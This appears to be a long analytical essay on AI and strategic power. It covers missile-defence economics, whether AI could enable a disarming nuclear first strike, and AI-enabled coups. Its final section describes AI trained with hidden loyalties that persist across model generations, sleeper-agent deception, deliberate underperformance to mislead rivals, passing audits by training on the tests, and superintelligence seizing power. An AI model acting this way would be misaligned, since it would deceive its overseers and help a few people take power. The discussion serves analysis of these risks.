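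Today's laser weapons run on electricity and shoot at much easier targets. The US Navy has put a 60-kilowatt laser called HELIOS on some destroyers, but it can damage only soft targets, such as rubber dinghies, at short range. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon demonstrated lasers of 20, 50 and 300 kilowatts in June 2026. The Pentagon wants to field such weapons in large numbers within three years, mainly because missiles are an expensive way to shoot down drones. A Ukrainian laser has reportedly shot down a fast, jet-powered Russian drone, which INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense* describes as a first.

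Israel's Iron Beam, a laser against drones and short-range rockets, shows how long the last steps before a weapon enters service can take. Its maker delivered it in December 2025, but it was still not operational eight months later (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline*). Israel had meanwhile tested it together with its Iron Dome interceptors and planned to give it a bigger role by the end of 2026.

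The most powerful of these lasers, at 300 kilowatts, is within a factor of four of the one in the worked example, but distance makes the real gap far larger. With the same mirror, a laser that can burn through a drone ten kilometres away would deliver one ten-thousandth of the intensity at 1,000 kilometres.

The American Physical Society reports widespread agreement that lasers able to destroy ICBMs in their boost phase will not be feasible within 15 years. That forecast does not account for AI doing the research, so it cannot settle the argument with Aschenbrenner, but it is evidence of how much work remains.

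### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since described a more modest first stage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), existing systems are meant to work together by 2028 to defend against a surprise strike on US leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Lasers and other new technology would follow by 2035.

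The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, an idea the US Air Force first took up in 1961. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Nobody has yet shown that an orbital interceptor can hit a missile.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does what the president ordered. About 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Together, the interceptors could engage only ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time. Thin air at that height would also drag them down, so the military might have to replace them about every five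 years.

Even at that price, the budget office warned, the system would not be an impenetrable shield against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein objects that outsiders multiply the price of an old system, which "is not what Golden Dome is doing". He may be right about some components, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. The two sides are probably also pricing different systems, since a defence against North Korea needs far fewer interceptors than one against Russia.

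Even the smaller version now has a funding problem. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) describes a dispute in November over the next year's funding. The Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary one. A Senate committee called this arrangement a threat to the programme's success and offered to add $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget.

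In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of successfully defending against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence without showing that it can intercept even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society's 2025 study, so the paper and the study are not independent judgments.

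### Why the attacker usually pays less

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends on more weapons. If it is above one, an attacker with the same budget can always add more weapons than the defender can afford to counter.

Interceptors in orbit would cost far more than the missiles they are meant to stop. The American Physical Society estimates that a defence against ten liquid-fuel North Korean missiles would need about 5,500 interceptors, if it allows 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. They would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. Adding an eleventh missile to the salvo would cost North Korea about $20 million. The United States would then need about 550 more interceptors to be sure of having one in the right place, at roughly 1,000 times the cost of the missile.

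The attacker can also improve its missiles instead of building more. North Korea's newer solid-fuel ICBM burns for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for its older liquid-fuel one. If the defence fires with no time for a decision, the shorter burn raises the number of interceptors needed against ten missiles from about 4,000 to about 16,000. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number to 36,000.

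Decoys shift the ratio in the same direction during the midcourse phase, because a balloon costs very little and each convincing one can use up several interceptors. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) judge in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which would avoid a ballistic missile shield.

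The ratio of 1,000 to 1 depends on the prices assumed. The physicists took most of theirs from a 2012 study and point out that commercial space companies have since cut costs sharply. SpaceX expected to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million a tonne, compared with $32 million to $54 million at the study's prices. If interceptors cost as little per tonne as Starlink satellites, the 5,500 would cost about $10 billion and the ratio would fall to about 50 to 1, though hardware made that cheaply might not be reliable enough. The ratio also assumes that a new ICBM costs $20 million, which is low. The planned American one, Sentinel, will cost about eight times as much once its development and silos are included.

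### Could AI reverse the ratio?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to stop a nuclear missile attack. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. AI then takes over most of the design, paperwork and management. If this cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender wins easily.

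His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of the work in both categories is office work, which AI could do without any progress in robotics. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on materials, parts, building and launching.

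If AI did all the research and office work for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of materials, parts and production would also have to fall by a factor of three to five.

Pimpale gives a plausible reason why it might. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, casing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. He thinks the potential savings are even larger for military equipment, because it requires more documentation and workers with security clearances.

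Pimpale's interceptor example requires a larger fall in cost than he forecasts. He expects costs to fall by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but a drop from $10 million to $100,000 is a factor of a hundred. A tenfold drop would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Mass production would also change the accounts he uses. A company that builds 50,000 interceptors spreads its research costs thinly even without AI, so AI could save less on each one.

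His argument also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. Building missiles takes engineering and paperwork too, so a state with good AI could use it to make them more cheaply. The table shows the effect on two starting ratios, Pimpale's illustrative 10 to 1 and the physicists' 1,000 to 1.

| Change in costs | From 10 to 1 | From 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's fall 3 times, attacker's stay the same | 3.3 to 1 | 333 to 1 |
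| Defender's fall 10 times, attacker's stay the same | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Defender's fall 100 times, attacker's stay the same | 0.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Defender's fall 10 times, attacker's fall 3 times | 3 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| Both fall 10 times | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

AI helps the defender only to the extent that it gives the defender an advantage over the rival. A rival whose AI is a year behind would still get cheaper missiles a year later. It could also use AI to design better decoys, faster-burning engines and anti-satellite weapons, all of which would make the defender's task larger and more expensive. Launching tens of thousands of interceptors would also take time, and the rival would see it happening.

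But a much richer defender can tolerate a bad ratio. At market exchange rates, the American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's but less than twice the size of China's, so a ratio of 10 to 1 might be bearable against Russia and ruinous against China. If one side's automated factories multiplied its output a hundredfold before the other side had any, it could afford even 100 to 1. Aschenbrenner's version of the argument relies on this kind of industrial lead, which makes it stronger than Pimpale's, but it requires robots and Pimpale's does not.

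### Which limits could AI move?

Some of these obstacles would remain no matter how clever the designer was. Others are problems that engineers have not solved yet, or that nobody has wanted to pay to solve.

| Obstacle | Kind | What superintelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A laser beam spreads with distance | Physical | Use larger mirrors or shorter wavelengths |
| Most satellites are out of range at any moment | Physical | Build more of them, or give each a longer reach |
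| Light decoys fly like warheads in space | Physical | Find small differences in how they look or respond |
| The boost phase lasts only minutes | Physical, but the attacker can shorten it | Detect launches sooner and fire without waiting for people |
| Powerful lasers, large space mirrors, cooling and aim | Engineering | Probably a great deal |
| Interceptors that miss or break down | Engineering | Improve designs and simulate many more tests |
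| Thousands of satellites and interceptors | Cost | Cut the price and automate production |

Decoys are the hardest case to classify. If a balloon with a warhead inside and an empty one look identical to every sensor, even a superintelligent AI could not tell them apart. The defence would need new data, perhaps from warming the balloons with a weak laser and watching how quickly they cool, or from bursting them. The attacker can respond with decoys that are heavier or carry their own heaters. Neither side is guaranteed to win, but the side with better AI would probably do better.

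Letting software decide when to fire the interceptors would save money immediately, because allowing 30 seconds for a human decision more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles. But the software could also mistake a harmless satellite launch for an attack and start a fight in space.

The physical limits allow for a very good shield, but it would need an enormous number of interceptors. *Situational Awareness* imagines thousands for each enemy missile, which is about what physicists estimate would be needed. They estimate that stopping a single solid-fuel ICBM requires 1,600 interceptors in orbit, or 3,600 if people are to have 30 seconds to decide. The number per missile would be lower against an arsenal spread across a large country, because different satellites would cover different missile fields.

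Pimpale wants tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. By the physicists' figures, 50,000 could counter a salvo of about 30 solid-fuel missiles from one region, or about 14 if time is left for a human decision. That is far too few interceptors to stop Russia's full arsenal, so he would use them only to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike.

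## Could a state with better AI destroy a rival's nuclear weapons first?

A missile defence has far fewer missiles to intercept if most of the enemy's are destroyed before launch. Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal at once a "splendid first strike". No state has tried one, because a rival with even a few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities.

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways a state can protect its arsenal: harden its weapons, hide them, or own so many that some will survive. They think better accuracy has undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the protection that numbers provide. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House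 technology official, are more confident that arsenals can survive, even against an enemy with advanced AI. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* and, in March 2026, on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### What protects nuclear forces today

A submarine on patrol can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so detection relies mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale thinks satellites could reveal a submarine's position only occasionally. Following it continuously would require underwater drones, which still have difficulty operating on their own.

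The defender could jam the sensors, release decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its boats close to home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be much less reassuring if AI sped up undersea sensing tenfold, as in a hypothetical example from Pruet and colleagues.

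During parts of the Cold War, Lieber and Press write, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy replies that this never came close to making possible a first strike that would destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The episode is still the best historical evidence for the worry about AI, because a superpower with strong reasons to protect its submarines was slow to adapt.

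Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night. The coalition that defeated Iraq's army in the 1991 Gulf War had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Satellites and drones now collect more images than human analysts can study, and AI is well suited to searching them, which could shrink the area an attacker has to bombard. The defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

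In peacetime, however, most of these trucks stay in their garrisons and only a fraction of the submarines are at sea. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible kind, since the attacker would have to search for only a handful of submarines.

Missile silos cannot be hidden, so they depend on concrete and numbers to survive. An attacker hardly needs AI to threaten them. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker aimed two of the 2017 warheads at each of 200 silos and the warheads failed independently, about two silos would survive on average.

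The main response to accurate missiles is launch on warning, the policy of firing once sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Russia and China have moved towards it. An attacker would try to confuse the sensors or strike before leaders could decide whether to launch. The policy also risks starting a war over a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented nuclear war by reporting a malfunction.

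Finally, somebody has to be able to give the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure the order could still be given. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Pimpale says it only passed the decision to officers in a bunker.

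Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that carry launch orders may be vulnerable. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and can keep backups that run on different software or on none. A successful hack might only delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to find the remaining weapons before the delay ended.

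### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. The attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, and its missile defence stops 90 per cent of those that survive. On average, 15 warheads survive the strike and 1.5 reach their targets. Each warhead has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of getting through, so the chance that none gets through is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent.

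| Warheads destroyed | Survivors stopped | Average number that land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

To be 95 per cent sure that no warhead lands, the attacker must keep each one's chance of getting through below about 1 in 5,800. If its defences stop 90 per cent of incoming warheads, its first strike can miss only about one warhead in 585. Even then, the attacker would run a one-in-twenty risk of losing at least one city.

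These figures assume that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. But a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which survive or are destroyed together. In an extreme case, the rival might keep all 300 warheads on three submarines, each of which the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying. The average number of warheads that land is still 1.5. The chance of destroying all three submarines is about 86 per cent, so a completely successful attack is far more likely than before. But if one submarine escapes, 100 warheads survive and about ten get past the defence.

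Weapons in different places can also survive for the same reason. A decoy that fools the attacker's AI once will probably fool it everywhere, and a leaked warning could send every mobile launcher out of its garrison on the same night. A planner who simply multiplies the probabilities of destroying each weapon will miss these dangers.

Strategists disagree about how useful it would be to destroy only part of a rival's arsenal. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, an approach that has long influenced American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think that being able to limit the damage makes a country's threats more believable. Long before AI made a perfect strike possible, it could therefore matter to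 a government willing to accept some losses.

### The case that AI could end deterrence

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on military power, he expects the winner to avoid significant casualties and writes that "it would simply be no contest". He does not estimate in that chapter how many of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive the sensors, drones and interceptors he describes, or discuss what the rival would do to protect them.

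Pimpale offers a more detailed scenario that does not require superintelligence. He supposes that the United States or China gains a clear lead in AI by the mid-2030s. The leader builds cheap interceptors and large numbers of satellites to track submarines and launchers. Engineers already understand the satellite technology, but it costs too much today. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to prepare.

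He also expects greater accuracy to weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. A more accurate missile can use a much smaller warhead, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to consider an attack, provided they believed the estimate and expected no retaliation.

Pimpale's plan combines a surprise attack with 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which nobody can launch secretly. The attack works best while the rival's trucks are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. A rival that watched the interceptors go up could keep its trucks on the road and send more submarines to sea, and the attacker would lose the easy targets that made a peacetime strike attractive. Pimpale answers that a state with better AI could develop new methods faster than the rival could adapt. That may be true of software and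 sensors, but it is less convincing against netting and dummy trucks, which take no advanced research.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers three routes around a nuclear deterrent:

- The attacker destroys the weapons, or the command system that controls them, in a first strike.
- The attacker builds defences against every kind of retaliation, including bombs that arrive by torpedo or that agents have smuggled in.
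- The attacker manages escalation. It never makes a demand big enough to provoke nuclear war, and it takes power in small slices, perhaps with AI that is extremely good at persuasion.

The essay's author doubts that the first route could work alone. The attacker would have to destroy everything at nearly the same moment, and would use up many of its warheads on stretches of ocean where a submarine might be. The author finds a first strike combined with defences more plausible. The third route avoids both problems, but nobody can reliably predict which demand will be the last a frightened government accepts. The target's leaders could also have AI advisers to help them see through propaganda.

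The author expects different results for different rivals. China could probably keep its deterrent because its own AI industry would help it adapt. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would only give it time that it could not use. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or outgrow. The author compares Russia's prospects with the fall of the Soviet Union, whose thousands of warheads deterred invasion but did not prevent political collapse.

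### The case that deterrence will probably survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that an attacker would have to succeed against submarines, trucks, silos and command systems together, while the defender needs only one of them to survive. The defender does not need equally good AI, because many of its best measures are crude, and a state that fears for its survival will pay for them. The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

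The weak point in this case is timing. According to Winter-Levy, a dangerous window opens if a state turns progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Both guests concede that a jump from human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their answer.

A breakthrough in analysing data that spies and satellites already collect would be especially dangerous because rivals might not notice it, whereas sensors across the ocean floor would be much easier to spot. The defender would need time to develop any countermeasure more complicated than a decoy, so the slow pace of submarine and warhead programmes worries Generous and colleagues.

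In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, raises a deeper doubt about whether hidden weapons can be found. Generals have promised near-perfect awareness before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and no armed force can do this.

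*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book, explains the book's two reasons why more data and computing power may never be enough. The first is deception. If some of the data are false, the analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and nothing in the data guarantees that the theory is right. The second is computational complexity, or how much work a problem takes to solve. Many different arrangements of hidden launchers could fit the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but they can also increase the amount of computation faster than computers improve, so the calculation could take far too long to be useful in a war.

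The argument from complexity is the weaker of the two. Complexity results usually describe the worst case, and Lin points out that real battlefields may be easier and that an approximate answer is often good enough. Better algorithms could also help. But an approximate answer is of little use to an attacker who needs to find every submarine.

Deception is harder to dismiss, because AI also makes it more effective. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025) describes in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* as systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false radio and radar signals. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own launchers and submarines better than any enemy does. It can run mock attacks on them to see which tricks work, while the attacker has to guess which tricks it will face.

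Lieber and Press could reply that the defender's advantage is shrinking, and their figures for silos support this. But they still expect powerful states to keep secure arsenals, while weaker ones struggle to do so. This is close to the forecast in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, although Lieber and Press reached theirs without assuming superintelligence. The two sides disagree most about China, which has fewer warheads than Russia but far more money and much better AI.

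### Could an attacker trust a strike it had never tried?

An attacker could test parts of its plan, but it could not rehearse the whole attack on the real targets. Its navy could practise tracking its own submarines and could follow foreign ones in peacetime, as the Americans did. The attacker could also fire missiles at dummy silos. But even testing malware inside a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulated network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is a closely guarded secret.

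Even successful tests can fall far short of proving that an AI system is reliable enough for a first strike. If a system finds a submarine in 100 trials out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that it misses no more than one target in 585, the rate in the earlier example, it would need about 1,750 successes in a row. Those trials would also have to resemble the real attack, which is difficult because the defender would save its best decoys for the attack itself.

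Doubts about the method as a whole also limit confidence in a first strike. If planners see a 10 per cent chance that the rival has a countermeasure they don't know about, they cannot be more than 90 per cent confident of total success, however many sensors they add. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it without question. Acting on that belief would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads.

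A leader could also trust the AI too much. Michael Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to overrate a new technology early on and stop looking for its errors. The difficulty of testing would restrain a careful government more than a reckless one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a first strike begins to pay:

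V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

V is the value of disarming the rival, I the cost of the attack, D the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and π the chance that it succeeds. If the cost of the attack is negligible, the 22 per cent chance of success in the worked example would justify attacking only if disarming the rival were worth about three and a half times the damage from retaliation. With a 95 per cent chance, it would need to be worth only one-nineteenth of that damage.

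The formula assumes that a state is safe if it waits. A leader who expects the rival to gain the same ability next year would see waiting as a risk too, and might strike at worse odds. The formula also uses a single figure for the damage, although the attacker could lose one city or fifty if the strike failed.

### Coercion without certainty

A state might not need to launch the strike if its rival believed it could. Pimpale suggests a leading country could build its forces openly and make its rival give in without a fight. The weaker government, too, would be unsure how many of its weapons would survive, so the attacker's uncertainty would not protect it completely.

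Winter-Levy doubts that such threats would achieve much. In the standard theory, the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends more on who is willing to run the greater risk than on who has more weapons. A government fighting for its existence usually has more at stake than one that wants to dominate it. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they have had little success making it give up anything it considers vital. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that applies this reasoning even to vulnerable arsenals and expects them to deter attackers strongly.

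A country is less willing to risk nuclear war over a smaller demand. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because it was not credible that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with far better AI could win one proxy war after another without attacking its rival's nuclear forces. If China had that lead, they argue, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

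*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with two co-authors, calls this kind of power "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state has also overcome everyone else's nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to achieve. It would not give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, but it might give one over countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a protector.

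### What a threatened state might do

The simplest response is to build more weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and expects it to reach about 1,000 by 2030. If the attacker in the worked example faced 600 warheads instead of 300, its chance of avoiding any hit would fall from 22 per cent to about 5 per cent. Against 1,000, it would be below 1 per cent. The attacker could also expand its own forces, and cheaper production might let it outbuild its rival, but it would have to stay ahead for years.

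Goldstein and Salib describe quicker and more dangerous options. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. If drones could assassinate the president and the successors, the government might give more people the power to launch. Other countries might copy Dead Hand and build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded signal to stop them. A desperate state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter the attacker. Missile defences couldn't prevent this because the bombs wouldn't need to be launched.

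All these measures make a state harder to disarm, but they also raise the risk that it will start a nuclear war by mistake. Even trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites will have more accidents. Horowitz expects states to take more of these risks with AI when they are less confident that their weapons would survive. Rendall and colleagues note that even a state that wrongly expects a first strike may be quick to fire in a crisis.

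Pruet and colleagues think a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's progress in AI. A government that expects the danger in ten years can build quieter submarines and more launchers. One that expects it within months can do little except disperse its weapons, loosen its control over them or strike first, perhaps at the rival's AI project instead of the rival's missiles.

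## How could a small group use AI to seize its own government?

The main difficulty for people who plot against their own government has always been that they need others to cooperate. Somebody has to drive the tanks, arrest the ministers and keep the power stations running the next morning, and any of those people may refuse or raise the alarm.

### Why coups need so many people

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game. In such a game, each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, so each has to guess what the others will do, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

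Historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) contrasts this theory with two older ones. One treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger side, and the other as an election among officers won by the more popular side. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana backed whichever side they expected to win, and said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

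Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. A coup can also collapse when people believe it is losing support. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters spread the story that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

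An invented example shows how an officer might decide. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, L the punishment for backing the loser, and g the value the officer places on staying loyal to the government. The officer joins the coup if:

p > 1/2 + g / (2L)

If loyalty matters a tenth as much to the officer as avoiding punishment, the officer joins once the coup seems more than 55 per cent likely to succeed. If the two matter equally, the officer won't join, however likely success seems.

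Critics think Singh underrates loyalty. Orbach points out that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the theory fits some other countries less well. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944 assumed that soldiers would not follow them while he was alive, and support for the coup collapsed when he survived. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that one of the coups in Singh's own book failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station, but the president addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

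Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change coups, explains to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how a coup can succeed with only a minority of soldiers behind it. A tenth of the army might be enough if it moves quickly and the other soldiers, most of whom oppose the coup, do not know how many of their colleagues agree with them.

Elected leaders can also seize power gradually, by filling the courts and parliament with supporters until nobody can stop them. Davidson calls this an executive coup and considers Venezuela the clearest example. An executive coup also needs cooperation from judges, officials and police. Even a successful military coup can fail later without cooperation. In one case in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed power back.

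### Three ways to do without people

In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assume AI far more capable than any that existed then. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

A leader could fill government and military jobs with AI that is openly loyal to that leader, and this need not look like a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow orders from the top. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In the civil service, cheap AI workers would let a leader enforce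 laws selectively against opponents on a scale that governments have never had the staff for.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it would seem to serve the ministry or army that uses it while working for somebody else. The head of an AI lab is best placed to arrange this, especially once AI has replaced most of the lab's engineers. The lab's AI could build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to the generation after that. An army might eventually buy weapons designed by these later models, and by then the original tampering would be hard to discover.

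Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Labs already use new models internally for months before they release them. If AI research accelerates, the internal models could become far more capable than the released ones. Lab executives, or officials who had taken over a lab, could then plan, hack and design weapons with help that nobody else could match.

| What the plotters have | Check it removes | Who could get it most easily | Main difficulty |
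|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | Heads of state, senior officers | Opponents can see it and fight it |
| AI with a secret loyalty | An institution's control over its own machines | Heads of AI labs | Somebody may discover it, even years later |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Opponents who can understand the plot and counter it | Heads of AI labs, or officials who control a lab | Good advice does not by itself control an army |

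Each of these advantages makes the others easier to gain. Openly loyal AI inside a lab can do the technical work of creating secret loyalties, so no human has to witness it. Exclusive access helps the plotters hide those loyalties from auditors, and it gives a president expert advice on getting loyal robots past a reluctant parliament. Secretly loyal AI can deliberately perform badly for everyone except its real master, so that rivals underestimate it.

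### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

By April 2025, developers could already train AI to deceive users about its intentions. Researchers had demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought considered such deception crude and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to tamper with a prominent model this way unnoticed.

An auditor can look for hidden aims in a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. The training code and records are especially useful, because creating a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. Auditors who can only question the finished model have a much harder job.

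Plotters who know the tests can train the model to pass them, so Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's behaviour should have no access to the tests that other staff use to check it. A lab far ahead of everyone else would also have better AI for hiding a loyalty than outsiders had for finding one. But plotters could never be sure they would escape detection, because somebody might keep a copy of the model and examine it five years later with a new method. Davidson thinks this risk might deter a lab's leaders for much of an intelligence explosion.

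### Aschenbrenner and the conquest of Mexico

Aschenbrenner argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly have enough power to seize control from pre ...", and he names the US government as a possible target. He thinks this could happen even without robots. Superintelligence could use the hacking, bioweapons and deception in his scenario of a quick military victory. It could also hack election and television systems, win over voters and outcompete whole countries economically.

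He says there is a precedent from the early 1500s, when Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million people. He also cites Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Incas and the Portuguese campaigns in the Indian Ocean. In his view, the Europeans won through better technology and greater "strategic and diplomatic cunning".

The figure of 500 leaves out most of the people who fought. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without local allies. The most important allies were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied food, shelter and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and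 Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The Spaniards were therefore roughly one per cent of the army, or less.

Cortés may not even have made some of the important decisions. According to Not Even Past, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the Tlaxcaltecs chose the route to the capital and planned a massacre on the way, at Cholula, to punish a former ally. HistoryNet reports that Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky to survive a civil war among the region's peoples.

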